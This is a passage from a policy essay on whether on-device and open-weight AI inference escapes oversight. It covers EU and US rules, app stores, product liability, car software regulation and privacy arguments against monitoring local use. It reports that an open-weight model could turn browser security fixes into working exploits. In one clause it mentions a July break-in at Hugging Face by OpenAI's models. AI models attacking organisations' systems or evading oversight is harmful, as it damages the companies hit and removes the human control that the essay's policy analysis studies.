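Phones are less closed, because an app can include its own model. Google offers a version of Gemma 4 that runs offline on the Pixel 10's AI processor. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemma 4 optimized for the Pixel 10's TPU* reports that Gemma 4 is also the basis of the next Gemini Nano. Google can therefore control the model it builds into a phone, while anyone can download a closely related one and change it.

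### Does on-device inference escape oversight?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Capable models fit on devices that people own.
2. Using them leaves no record that an outsider can check.
3. Nobody else can intervene.

How capable a model must be to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. The models built into phones are good at dictation, summaries and simple tasks, and Apple's phones send the hardest requests to its private cloud. A phone's own model adds little to what a criminal could do with a search engine. Workstations are more worrying. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level in January, people with enough hardware of their own may have the same ability by the end of summer. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security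 fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, for roughly $1,000 each.

The low speed of a single machine limits the harm it can do. At 40 tokens a second, a workstation writes about 3.5 million tokens a day for a single user. One Jalapeño chip running Kimi K2.5 processed about 300 times as many, though that figure includes prompts and comes from serving many users at once. Someone who wanted to run thousands of agents would need a lot of hardware and would probably rent it from a compute provider, which might notice. But many crimes require only one good answer, or a single agent that has plenty of time.

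Closed devices differ in whether they record local use. A phone may keep no record of requests because its maker sells it on privacy, while a car may keep detailed records of what its driving software did. On a laptop or office server, outsiders can't see requests unless someone gives them access. Ansari therefore treats local use as a gap that the mechanisms available to cloud providers don't cover. The computer may still hold saved conversations that police can seize with a warrant, and an agent that attacks another company's systems leaves traces there. These records help investigators after a crime but rarely help anyone prevent it.

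A maker of closed devices can disable a feature on millions of phones or cars with one update. This is slower than stopping a job in a data centre, because some devices are offline and some owners postpone updates. Nobody can intervene in this way on an open machine. If Z.ai withdrew GLM-5.3 from its website, every existing copy would keep working, and anyone with a copy could pass it on.

The argument therefore applies only to open machines, and mainly to those large enough to run the best open-weight models. It doesn't apply to cars, and it applies to phones only when an owner installs an unapproved model or an app that nobody checks.

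### Where rules can still act

Nobody can recall open weights, so the decision to release them is the most important one to regulate. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model crosses the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Many models that run on laptops can stay below that threshold. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens takes about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about half the threshold. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data would take less than a tenth of the threshold.

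The US federal government does not require developers to get approval before releasing weights. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety policies and reports, but its threshold is ten times the EU's. The White House has a voluntary framework for checking frontier models for cyber risk. The framework reportedly did not yet cover open-source models in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

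App stores are a useful place to check AI models on phones, but they are almost irrelevant on machines that let users install software from anywhere. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest stores, including Apple's and Google's, to assess and reduce serious risks from their services. The Digital Markets Act limits Apple's power by requiring it to allow competing stores on iPhones, though Apple still screens the apps they offer. No US federal law requires stores to examine the models inside apps. Several states have passed laws about checking users' ages, but these don't address what a model can do.

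Product liability law gives makers a reason to be careful even when no official inspects the model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A maker can be liable for harm caused by a faulty update, or by its failure to supply a safety update while the product is under its control. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that builds a free model into a paid product is liable even though the model's author may not be. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

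Cars face the strictest rules. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of car before the maker can sell it. Under UN Regulation 156, which has covered all new cars in the EU since July 2024, the maker also needs an approved system for managing software updates. If an update affects something the authority approved, the maker may need further approval before releasing it.

US carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts afterwards. It requires reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and it can order recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot software did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it delivered the remedy as an over-the-air update. This is probably the best example of a regulator changing AI software on devices that people already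 owned, and it worked because Tesla controlled the software on its cars.

Laws that require updates also strengthen control over phones and home devices. Since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report security flaws that attackers are actively using. From December 2027 they will also have to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Google already promises seven years for the Pixel 11. The Act excludes cars, which have their own rules. The United States does not generally require makers to update consumer devices, though the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its support promises.

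None of these updates lets a laptop maker remove an open-weight model that the laptop's owner chose to install. An update could in theory make the operating system refuse unapproved models, but the laptop would then no longer be an open machine.

### The case for leaving local use unmonitored

People use local models for things they might otherwise write in a diary or ask a doctor. An argument against monitoring this use runs as follows:

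1. To monitor inference on a personal device, someone has to install software there that reads the owner's requests and that the owner can't remove.
2. A government or company could later use the same software to look for other things.
3. A determined criminal can use a machine without it.
4. Monitoring would therefore expose ordinary people while missing many of those it was meant to catch.

Apple's experience supports the concern that checks on a device could later be used for other purposes. In August 2021 it announced software that would check photos being uploaded from iPhones to its cloud for known images of child abuse, with the check done on the phone before upload. Security researchers and civil-liberties groups warned that governments could make Apple search for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. Requests to a language model can reveal more than photos,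 and a filter for dangerous requests would have to judge what a person meant, not just match known files.

Local models also give people some independence. A user can still run an open-weight model after a provider closes their account. A journalist can run one in a country where the government watches cloud services. Companies can also use local models for defence, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated because attackers change tactics much faster than organisations such as hospitals can respond.

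Papadatos's objection is serious, but it is mainly a reason to control which models are released. If a model could help one person kill thousands, monitoring every laptop would be a poor way to prevent it, because a single unmonitored machine would be enough. Testing models before release, and withholding the weights of the few that are too dangerous, would protect people better and wouldn't require anyone to read private requests. The privacy argument against monitoring is much weaker for cars. A driving model can kill people who never agreed to use it, and a record of how the car behaved before a crash reveals far less about its owner than a conversation does.
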